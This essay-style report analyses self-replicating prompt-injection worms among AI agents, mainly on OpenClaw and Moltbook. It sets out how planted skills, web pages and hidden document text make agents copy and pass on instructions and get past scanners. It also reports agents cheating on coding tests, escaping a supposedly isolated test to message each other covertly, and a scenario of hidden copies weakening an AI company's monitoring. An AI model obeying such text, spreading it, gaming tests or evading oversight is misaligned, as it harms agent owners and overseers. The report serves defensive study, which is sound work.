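Providers can still end an outbreak without reaching every agent. Suppose R is 3, agents mix at random, and providers make two-thirds of them immune by blocking the text. Each carrier then creates one new carrier on average, and any further blocking makes the outbreak shrink. In general, the immune share has to exceed 1 − 1/R for an outbreak to shrink. A few hobbyists with private models wouldn't keep an outbreak going, but a community where nearly everyone uses one could sustain its own.

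A worm that carries its own model doesn't need a provider, but it has to move a very large file. TechRadar reports that Anthropic's researchers expect transfers of several gigabytes and unusual traffic between devices to reveal such worms, so a worm must spread more slowly to stay hidden. A self-replicating instruction is a few sentences long and leaves no such trace.

### How ClawHub and Moltbook responded

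The best-documented response to hostile content for agents comes from ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill marketplace. According to Xakep's *Исследователи нашли сотни вредоносных навыков для OpenClaw* (2026), more than 230 malicious skills appeared there and on GitHub between 27 January and 1 February. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could upload a skill. Some of the malicious skills had thousands of downloads, and one, "What Would Elon Do", reached the top of the rankings through manipulation while it sent users' data to outside servers. Xakep reported on 4 February that Steinberger said the project couldn't check the huge number of submissions and that users were responsible for judging skills.

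ClawHub then brought in VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, the new system approves skills that look harmless, labels suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and rescans every active skill daily, but it can't catch targeted prompt injection. AgentWorm's skills would be hard for such a scanner to detect because they rely on setup directions in ordinary language, and the researchers got past a scanner on Hermes Agent by rewriting their skills.

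Up to eight days passed between the first of these uploads and Steinberger's statement that the project couldn't check them all. ClawHavoc's operators could reach more victims during the delay, but the attack didn't grow exponentially because it didn't spread from agent to agent. A self-replicating skill could have. If the number of carriers doubled every day, one carrier would become 256 in eight days. If it doubled every 12 hours, the total would pass 65,000, more than all the active OpenClaw installations that Zhang and colleagues report.

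Moltbook's owners intervened more drastically, though for a different reason. On 31 January they took the site offline to fix its exposed database, which stopped all posting, and the restart logged out every agent. A forum can hardly do more to interrupt spread. But the shutdown would not have removed instructions already saved in an agent's AGENTS.md file, and the agent could have resumed posting them as soon as its owner reconnected it.

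The operator of a central forum could also edit a spreading post instead of deleting it, or update the page that agents regularly fetch for instructions to tell them how to remove the text. An intruder could change the posts and instructions too. Fortune reported that researchers from Wiz, the company that found the open database, confirmed that they could change live posts.

### Faithful copies need a source

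The two routes by which AgentWorm spreads most reliably over several hops, skill packages and web pages, depend on the package or page staying online. If the host removes it, no other agent can be infected by that route, however many agents still recommend it. Agents already infected keep the worm's text in their files and can still do harm.

Crustafarianism, the invented religion on Moltbook, had a source of this kind. Mondaq's *What Is OpenClaw, And Why Should You Care?* (2026) describes a website where an agent could become a "prophet" by running a script that changed the agent's configuration files. Mondaq calls this a self-replicating payload but doesn't report that the script made agents recruit others. If agents came to the site only because people or posts directed them there, the religion spread by broadcast, and closing the site would have stopped the spread.

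An attacker can put the same page on several sites or move it when one host removes it. But agents that saved the old address will keep recommending it, so the attacker needs a way to send them the new one. AgentWorm's third command, which fetches orders from the attacker's server, would do this, but defenders can then shut down that server too.

Text that contains everything it needs has no such weak point. It tends to wear out instead, as AgentWorm's direct messages did.

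Agents with a command line can get around this problem by copying a file exactly, as one did with a script on Papadopoulos and colleagues' local copy of Moltbook. But exact copies are easy to find, because a platform that has identified one can search for the rest. Rewording hides the text from such a search but makes the request to pass it on more likely to disappear. So unless a message can survive being reworded at every hop, defenders have either a source to remove or a fixed text to search for.

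### Maintainers, payment services and owners

OpenClaw's maintainers could protect most new users by turning on the sandbox by default or adding a warning like the one in the "mind virus" experiments, but they can't see which agents already carry a self-spreading instruction. Outsiders can find some installations by scanning the internet. Tech Trenches' *AI Agent Platforms* cites counts from different security companies, ranging from 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January to over 135,000 on 12 February. The companies may have counted differently, so the figures don't show how fast the number grew. A scan might help someone warn owners, but it can't show whether an agent's AGENTS.md file contains such an instruction.

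eggsyntax suggests that defenders might also use security flaws in agent software to shut down agents that nobody controls. This would work only until the maintainers fixed the flaws, which they have good reason to do for everyone else's sake.

Payment services are mainly useful for stopping agents that no longer have owners. A bank can block a stolen card, but eggsyntax suspects that agents paid in cryptocurrency tokens could switch to new tokens faster than anyone could shut the old ones down. When a post spreads among ordinary OpenClaw agents, their owners are already paying to run them, and no single payment looks unusual.

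Owners can switch off their own agents at any time. If they delete the text from AGENTS.md but leave it in a memory file, a heartbeat list or an installed skill, the agent may pick it up again. OpenAI had a similar problem when later agents used material that earlier ones had left behind. It is safer to stop the agent first and check everything it loads before restarting it.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, suggests that people may need to release agents that act as "white blood cells" against hostile ones. Chris Inglis, a former US National Cyber Director, has suggested that AI worms could serve benevolent purposes. Agents that find and report hostile posts seem useful. A fix that spreads by persuading agents to edit their own files would be riskier, since it would work only on agents that accept such requests from strangers, and attackers could imitate it.

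### The cost of earlier worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, respectively. Both destroyed or locked data. WannaCry's code contained an accidental kill switch, which halted the attack after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had designed it to keep the damage within Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions of either could have cost around $100 billion.

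They argue that such worms are rare because they need an "elite exploit", a way to take control of widely used software without any action by the user. Both worms used exploits that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. In a survey that ended in January 2026, experts and forecasters considered a scenario in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop exploits like these. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, so the result is a rough guide.

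A self-replicating instruction doesn't need a sophisticated exploit, because it gets agents to use access they already have. This makes it much easier to write but also limits the damage. WannaCry could lock the files on any vulnerable computer it reached, whereas an instruction works only on computers that run agents, and only if the agent follows it. Even if it spread to all 40,000 active OpenClaw installations, the outbreak would be much smaller than Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*.

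### Why experts disagree about severity

eggsyntax expects replicating agents to be a costly nuisance, much like computer viruses. They would run scams, send spam and use up other people's computing power, but would not threaten civilisation. This kind of nuisance can last a long time. In 2021, authorities in eight countries seized servers and made arrests to stop the malware Emotet, and within a year it was spreading again. In comments on the essay in March, eggsyntax put the chance of serious harm from replicating agents in 2026 below 20%, leaving aside scams that people start.

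Several security professionals see AI worms as a familiar problem that existing defences can contain. In TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, Trevor Horwitz of the security company TrustNet argues that a worm would spread less easily through real company networks than through a laboratory network because real ones are "messy". Mike Wilkes of Aikido Security recommends "all the boring controls", such as fixing known flaws quickly, dividing networks into parts and removing default passwords. These controls would help against the Toronto worm, which broke into computers through known weaknesses. They would help less against AgentWorm, which needs no software flaw or stolen password, although giving agents less access would limit the harm.

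Others doubt that the experiments matter much in practice. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne called Anthropic's work on household devices "nifty stunt hacking" in a Guardian article that Formosa Deportiva reposted. In the same article, Jonas Guan, who helped build the Toronto worm, said that worms behave in predictable ways that defenders can detect and block. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told AFP that people who use AI to improve their hacking are the biggest current threat, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026).

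Anthropic's researchers are more worried about worms that run their own models on household devices. CBS News reported that they told readers to prepare for a world where replicators are "here to stay", because there would be "no centralized point to shut off". This is plausible because the makers of cheap devices often can't or won't fix them. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy a new one. But the researchers expect infections to double over days rather than minutes, which would give defenders time to respond. They based their estimate of how far a worm could spread on only one kind of gadget and one past network of hijacked devices.

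Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote in a personal capacity that it felt more than halfway to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier. She expects that within about six months, agents will be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. That group could weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models as they arrived. If the company gave the agents more of its work, and governments and armies came to depend on the same systems, the agents could eventually seize power.

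Cotra's argument has several steps that nobody has observed, and she isn't predicting a takeover in six months. The agents in July were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. One reader asked why OpenAI hadn't run the test on machines with no network connection, which would at least have blocked the route the agents used. Cotra's scenario also takes place inside one company. A post that spreads among home users' agents would not put those agents in a position to monitor an AI laboratory or train its next model.

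### What would turn a nuisance into a disaster

The disagreement depends partly on which systems the infected agents can reach. An OpenClaw agent can empty its owner's bank account or leak a client's files, which is serious for the people involved. An agent that manages a hospital's computers or an AI company's training runs could do much more harm. Text that is harmless on a hobbyists' forum might therefore become dangerous if an employee's agent carried it into the company's systems.

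Many weak machines can also do a lot of damage if they act together. In 2016, criminals used Mirai, a worm that had taken over routers and cameras, to attack Sony's PlayStation Network. According to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, the attack also hit Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, and many people couldn't reach Amazon, Reddit and other sites. Agents that only repeat a tip about dates could clog a forum, but they couldn't coordinate an attack like this without shared orders. If those orders come from one server, defenders can look for it. Agents that organise themselves, as OpenAI's did on their message board, would be harder to stop this way.

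But they might not cooperate. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave three copies of one Claude model the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language. Their tasks conflicted, and the copies used self-replicating malware against one another despite running on the same model.

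Finally, the harm depends on whether the infection adapts when people try to remove it. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied the Mirai worm, told Engadget that people had to rework it for each new type of chip. He expects AI to take over some of this work, which would change the economics of attacks more than the kinds of attack. In one of Anthropic's tests, copies that inherited notes from earlier attempts raised their success rate from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, according to Scripps News. An instruction on a forum would not improve in a comparable way unless the agents that carry it also recorded what worked and rewrote it.

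If infected agents do adapt, a partial clean-up could make the problem worse. One commenter on *Personality self-replicators* compared this to antibiotic resistance. If defenders remove most of the agents and then stop, the agents best able to survive the clean-up remain, and they can spread again with less competition. eggsyntax agreed that this could happen, provided the agents had already begun to vary and compete. The risk would be lower while the agents are still identical copies, so defenders have a better chance if they act early.

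## What evidence would separate a real risk from speculation?

Estimates of the harm an outbreak could do assume that it would spread. The evidence people cite for that assumption ranges from a hostile post that may not have fooled anyone to a simulated outbreak that reached nearly every agent.

### From planted text to a growing outbreak

Each finding in this list is stronger evidence than the one before it:

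1. Somebody has planted a text that tells agents what to do.
2. An agent obeys it.
3. The instruction persists after the session ends.
4. The agent passes it on without a person asking it to.
5. The agent that receives it does the same.
6. The instruction spreads between agents with different owners and different models.
7. The number of carriers grows.

The order isn't strict, since an agent can repost a text without saving it.

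*A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) describes an attack on Microsoft Copilot for Word, a product that many people use. The researcher, Håkon Måløy, hid instructions in a document as tiny white text on a white background. Copilot strips out color and font size before it processes a document, so the model received the instructions like any other text and copied them into the new document it was writing. The attack repeats when someone uses that new document as a source.

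On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its internal system for finding attacks had discovered self-replicating instructions in simulated environments, where agents copied them into their own emails and files (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulation.

The longest known chains come from the "mind virus" experiments of Papadopoulos and colleagues. According to Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026), all four texts that told agents to carry out an action survived 20 hops between agents in one test. Some changed along the way and then infected new agents more often than the originals did.

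| Case | Setting | Strongest finding | Not yet shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam's 506 posts | Moltbook | Planted text exists | Whether any agent obeyed |
| Zenity Labs' link | Moltbook | Agents obeyed | Whether they recruited other agents |
| OpenAI's message board | One company's test | Agents took up habits from each other | New goals, different owners |
| OpenAI's self-replicating texts | Simulation | Agents passed the text on | Any effect outside the simulation |
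| Måløy's Word documents | Microsoft's product | Copies led to further copies | Spread among strangers |
| Zhang and colleagues' AgentWorm | Isolated copies of OpenClaw | Up to five hops | Different owners, a busy channel |
| Zha and Wang's worms | Three agent programs | Three hops across programs | Success rates, different owners |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues' texts | Simulated chain of agents | 20 hops | Reliable spread on a forum |
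| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | Simulated users | The number of carriers grew | Mixed models, owners who clean up |

On Moltbook, where the agents had thousands of different owners, the evidence shows only that agents obeyed instructions, not that they passed them on. In the cases where instructions spread through longer chains of agents, researchers or a single company controlled all the agents. Researchers can mix models in a laboratory, but they can't easily reproduce thousands of owners who chose their own settings and don't know about the experiment.

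### Other reasons why agents behave alike

Suppose Ana's agent starts writing dates with the year first, and a week later Ben's agent, which reads its posts, does the same. Ben's agent may have picked up the format from those posts. But Ben may have asked for it, both agents may run on a model that tends to write dates this way, or both may have read the same guide to naming files. In any of these cases, Ben's agent would have started using the format even if it had never read a post by Ana's.

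People who study friendship have the same problem. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, start from a question that parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Joey's friend Ian might jump because Joey inspired him, because the two became friends through a shared love of thrills, or because the bridge is collapsing. The shared love of thrills is an example of homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. The collapsing bridge is an example of what *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls "environmental confounding", where people with ties also share surroundings that affect them.

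Homophily alone can produce a large false effect. Suppose a forum has a programmers' group and a poetry group of equal size, and agents read only their own group's posts. Each programmer's agent has a 60% chance of using year-first dates, each poet's agent has a 10% chance, and no agent copies another. A researcher who doesn't know about the groups picks agents at random and checks one agent that each of them reads. A picked agent has a 53% chance of using year-first dates if the agent it reads uses them and a 25% chance if it doesn't, so the habit looks contagious.

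Connected agents may behave alike because one influenced another (contagion) or because similar agents tend to connect (homophily). Shalizi and Thomas prove that data on ties and behavior can't separate the two if a hidden trait affects both ties and behavior, unless the researcher makes strong assumptions. Knowing who acted first doesn't solve this. In one of their simulations, nobody influenced anybody, yet people's past behavior still predicted what their contacts did later. If a researcher knew which agents shared the trait, they could compare agents within each group, and the false effect would disappear.

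Earlier research on people offers a partial way to separate influence from similarity. Researchers could compare Ana's agent with a third agent that is just as similar to Ben's but that Ben's agent has never read. If Ben's agent follows Ana's more closely than it follows the third, the difference is probably due to influence.

Hidden traits may be less of a problem with agents than with people, because an owner could give researchers the agent's configuration files, the name of its model and a record of what it read. No comparable record exists of a person's temperament. An experiment avoids the problem altogether. If Ian jumps off a bridge partly because Joey did, stopping Joey will make Ian less likely to jump.

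### What Moltbook's records can separate

In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026; not the Li who studied posting rhythms) found sorting that looked like imitation. Over 100 days, posts grew measurably more alike in 12 of the 42 Moltbook groups studied and less alike in eight. But agents that stayed in a group for a long time didn't come to write more alike. Newcomers already wrote like the group they joined, and agents that fitted in stayed active longer.

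*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found that, on average, commenting on a post did not make an individual agent's later posts more similar to that post. *MoltNet*'s finding that early hostility in a thread leads to hostile replies is harder to interpret, because a hostile thread may attract agents that were already hostile. Ben chaabane and colleagues similarly warn that in their own study of moods, a reply connects two posts but doesn't show that one caused the other.

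A shared source can change thousands of agents at once. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) compared archived copies of the instruction files that Moltbook's agents fetched and identified six datable changes. Around 1 March, a new version added an instruction not to post just because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. Someone who saw only the posts might have thought that restraint was spreading from agent to agent. Some habits, such as a flattering tone, stayed the same through all six changes, and Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute these to the models.

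These studies are good evidence against widespread imitation on Moltbook, but they provide little evidence about rare self-replicating instructions. If 50 of the site's 179,000 agents had passed on the tip about dates, the averages would hardly have changed.

### Choosing at random who reads a text

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, ruled out homophily, the tendency of similar agents to group together, by assigning agents' companions at random. They gave 420 teams of three agents coding tasks that no agent could pass honestly, because one test contradicted the instructions. A fourth, scripted agent said that it had cheated and that everyone does, said that it had reported the problem honestly, or stayed silent.

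With a silent companion, 62.9% of agents cheated, compared with 66.2% after the confession and 55.7% after the honest message. These differences are small partly because some models always cheated and others never did. The rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro varied much more. It was 78.3% with a silent companion, 98.3% after the confession and 45.0% after the honest message. The confession therefore raised DeepSeek's rate by about 20 percentage points, but without the silent teams for comparison, an observer might have blamed it for almost all of the cheating by DeepSeek agents.

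Agents also adopted the companion's excuse. Among those that cheated, 13.7% called cheating normal practice after the companion confessed, compared with 3.4% when the companion was silent. One agent called cheating "the team norm", although the only evidence for this was one scripted message.

A message can therefore change both what an agent does and how it justifies it. But Ozer and colleagues found no clear evidence that the ordinary agents then influenced one another. Only 60 of the 1,260 agents posted anything, which isn't surprising because the researchers had told them not to discuss their tasks. The experiment shows more rigorously than the Moltbook evidence does that a message can change an agent, but it was a poor test of whether that agent then influences others.

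A forum could run a similar experiment with a harmless tip. Researchers would recruit a few thousand owners and show the tip to a randomly chosen half of their agents. The tip would contain a made-up term that appears nowhere else, such as "tarvelin dates". If an agent in the other half later used the term, it must have picked it up from another agent or a person, because the forum never showed that agent the original tip. Agents might drop the term when they reword the tip, so the tip could also include an odd example that might survive, such as the date 31 February.

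This would measure two of the three quantities that determine the reproduction number, R. The first, p, is the share of agents that adopt the tip after reading it and also pass it on. The second, g, is how quickly carriers lose the text, which researchers could measure by checking the agents' files every day. To find the third, c, they would also need to know how many agents read each carrier's posts per day. Agents don't always read the messages available to them. In Ozer and colleagues' experiment, none of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents opened the scripted message, because they submitted their work as soon as the tests passed.

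### Family trees and reading logs

If each of the first readers got a different made-up word, researchers could tell whose copy had reached whom and draw a family tree. R is the average number of direct descendants per carrier, so they could measure it from the tree without estimating c, p and g separately. *Share-Borne AI Virus* traced infections this way in its simulations. In one, a single file led to 22 of the 30 infections, directly or through later copies.

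A study that ends too early makes spread look weaker than it is. In the smaller simulations, 65 of 69 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended before anyone could tell whether the chain of infections had stopped. Correcting for this gives an estimated 98% chance that a chain continues at each hop. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Luna is 71%, which means about half the surviving chains would die out every two hops.

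The definition of a carrier also affects the result. In the same simulations, 98% of DeepSeek agents remembered the attacker's goal, but only 71% also remembered enough of the instructions to pass it on. Counting every agent that remembered the goal would have overstated the number of carriers. Papadopoulos and colleagues used a strict definition in their tests with teams of coding agents. They had a language model score each agent's memory file from 0 to 3 and counted only agents whose file scored 3, meaning it clearly promoted the planted idea. This definition would miss an agent that repeated the idea once and saved nothing.

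Trees are less reliable when nobody has planted markers. If two agents post the same odd mistake, one may have copied the other, or both may have copied a third. Logs that link what an agent read to what it then saved and posted would show which happened. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts telling agents to act were common, and it suggests that future studies use records of what agents did and which tools they used. Complete logs would provide c, p and g together.

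Owners have good reason to keep their logs private, because the logs may contain emails and passwords. A program on the owner's computer could search the logs for the marked text and report only when it appeared.

Searching for unknown instructions is harder. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested an existing classifier that checks whether a remembered instruction seems to come from someone other than the user. The classifier flagged every infected memory from the main attack, but also 4 of 24 harmless ones that looked like instructions. If 40 of 40,000 agents were carriers and every other agent had one such harmless memory, a search at those rates would flag all 40 carriers and more than 6,600 uninfected agents.

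### Decoy agents

Researchers could also put their own agents on a public forum, with ordinary settings and nothing worth stealing, and record what the agents adopt from it. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) gave its own agents different rules for using Moltbook. One, called Drifter, could post at its own discretion but was told to keep no memory. Running an agent like this alongside one that keeps a memory would help show how much memory adds to spread.

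Researchers can use decoys to measure how often agents on the forum become infected, which depends on p and on how many hostile texts each agent reads. If 100 decoys ran for 30 days without any becoming infected, researchers could be fairly confident that the rate was below one infection per 1,000 agents per day. Among 40,000 similar agents, that could still mean up to 40 new infections a day. To test whether a decoy passes a text on, researchers could let a second decoy read its posts on a private copy of the forum.

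Security researchers already use decoys to catch AI attackers. *Optional Traps* (2026) used ordinary fake files and a "canary" login, which no legitimate user has reason to try. The canary would expose a text that tells agents to steal passwords, but not one that gives advice about dates. Attackers can also learn to avoid decoys. In *Say Shibboleth* (2026), one attacking agent correctly identified decoy servers in 97% of cases when its prompt listed the signs of a decoy, and in 19% without the list. Avoidance matters less on a forum, because whoever writes a post usually can't choose which agents read it.

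### Outages and rule changes

While a forum is offline, c is zero there, so a habit that agents pick up from its posts should stop gaining new adopters. A habit that comes from their owners or models could keep spreading elsewhere. Whether carriers resume posting the text after the outage would also show how well it persists. Moltbook's outage was a poor test because it also logged every agent out, and the agents that came back first may not have been typical.

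Rule changes can also serve as tests. On 5 February, Moltbook changed its instructions to agents from checking the site every few hours to checking it every 30 minutes. Agents should then have read more, so a text that had narrowly failed to spread might have started spreading. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute that week's surge in comments to the new instructions, but the probable bot farm that Li identified wrote nearly all its comments on the day of the change and may explain much of the surge.

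A forum could avoid such coincidences by showing a post to some randomly chosen groups of agents a few days later than to others. If the text spreads through reading, each group should start adopting it only after its own delay ends.

### Testing without starting an outbreak

An experiment on spread could get out of control, as Robert Morris's worm did in 1988. Even if the tip is harmless, an agent's owner who agrees to take part can't consent for strangers whose agents read the same forum. Researchers could limit the risk by testing spread only on a closed forum whose members have all consented. On the open web, they could use texts that don't ask agents to pass anything on.

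The tip could also include an expiry date and a fixed phrase that makes every copy easy to find. Before they start, the researchers should have a way to remove the tip from agents' files as well as from the forum.

Researchers should also check that the test is really isolated. OpenAI meant its July test to be isolated, but its agents found a way out. Ozer and colleagues ran their agents' code in containers without network access, and the team chat existed only inside their software. A closed forum is safer but less realistic, since owners who volunteer may be more careful than most, and a small forum has fewer posts competing for attention.

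Publishing the results is also risky, because an attacker could reuse a text that spreads well in a test. Måløy described the attack on Copilot but withheld the wording of the instructions.

### What should change each side's mind

If an outbreak is realistic, the made-up word should reach agents whose owners never saw the tip, and then spread from them to others. Some decoys with default settings should also adopt strangers' instructions. If trials with popular models and well-designed texts kept finding an R far below 1, growth would be less of a concern, though an attacker could still do harm by broadcasting a text directly to many agents.

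Evidence that a simple defence holds up against people trying to defeat it also matters. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran 15 rounds of attempts to find texts that would get past their one-paragraph warning on Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Xakep, they tried more than 150 versions, and none infected more than one agent in a chain. This is good evidence that the warning works on that model, but AgentWorm overcame other written rules on other models.

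If the danger is mostly speculative, apparent spread should disappear once researchers account for agents that share owners, models or sources, and real chains should end after a hop or two. A documented chain through four agents with different owners, with logs showing that none of the owners had asked for it, should convince skeptics that this kind of spread happens outside the laboratory. To show that outbreaks grow, researchers would also need to find an R above 1 among agents with ordinary settings, without arranging which agents interact. An R above 1 means that each affected agent spreads the content to more than one other agent on average.

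Both sides should say in advance what counts as a carrier and how long a trial should run, as Ozer and colleagues did when they registered their hypotheses before collecting data. Otherwise, either side could explain away an unwelcome result by saying the text was badly written or the agents were unusually careless.

### How much the lack of a known outbreak proves

If an outbreak would almost certainly have been noticed, a lack of reports is strong evidence that none has happened. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a harmless instruction has already spread widely. The lack of reports should lower that estimate to about 1% if such an outbreak had a 95% chance of being noticed, but only to about 15% if it had a 30% chance.

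A fast outbreak would be hard to miss. If the number of carriers doubled daily from one, it would pass 40,000, roughly the number of active OpenClaw installations, in about 15 days. Researchers have collected millions of Moltbook posts, so they would probably have found a text that spread this quickly there. But if the number doubled monthly, reaching 40,000 would take about 15 months, longer than OpenClaw has existed. An outbreak like that could still be small and unnoticed, especially if it spread through private chats or shared files.

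A lack of public reports doesn't mean that nothing has happened, because even public activity by agents can go unreported for months. *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article that draws on a Reuters report, describes a German-language wiki for programmers that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. Two outsiders searching the web for unauthorised activity by agents found more than 15,000 edits there in late August. The wiki's administrator had begun deleting the pages in June, and OpenAI had known for weeks without announcing it. The agents were exchanging messages with one another, not infecting strangers' agents.

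The failed attempts on Moltbook are better evidence than a lack of reports would be, because somebody did try to make a text spread there. But they don't show what a determined attacker could do. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that it took 4,002 test runs to find a text that spread reliably on GPT-5.6 Luna. The search on Grok 4.6 stopped after 571 runs without finding one because of the cost, and the paper warns that this doesn't show the model is immune. Most people who post on a forum for fun probably make far less effort.

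Attackers may also have had little reason to try. According to Joos, Måløy's attack on Copilot still worked 144 days after Microsoft was told about it, yet there was no known outbreak. An attacker who wants passwords can upload a malicious skill and wait for people to install it, without needing text that spreads by itself.

Model providers could look for evidence of spread by searching the configuration files they receive for unusual sentences that recur across different owners' accounts. Owners often copy the same templates, so a match wouldn't prove that an instruction had spread from agent to agent. But a thorough search that found no unexplained matches would be much stronger evidence against such spread than the lack of public reports is.
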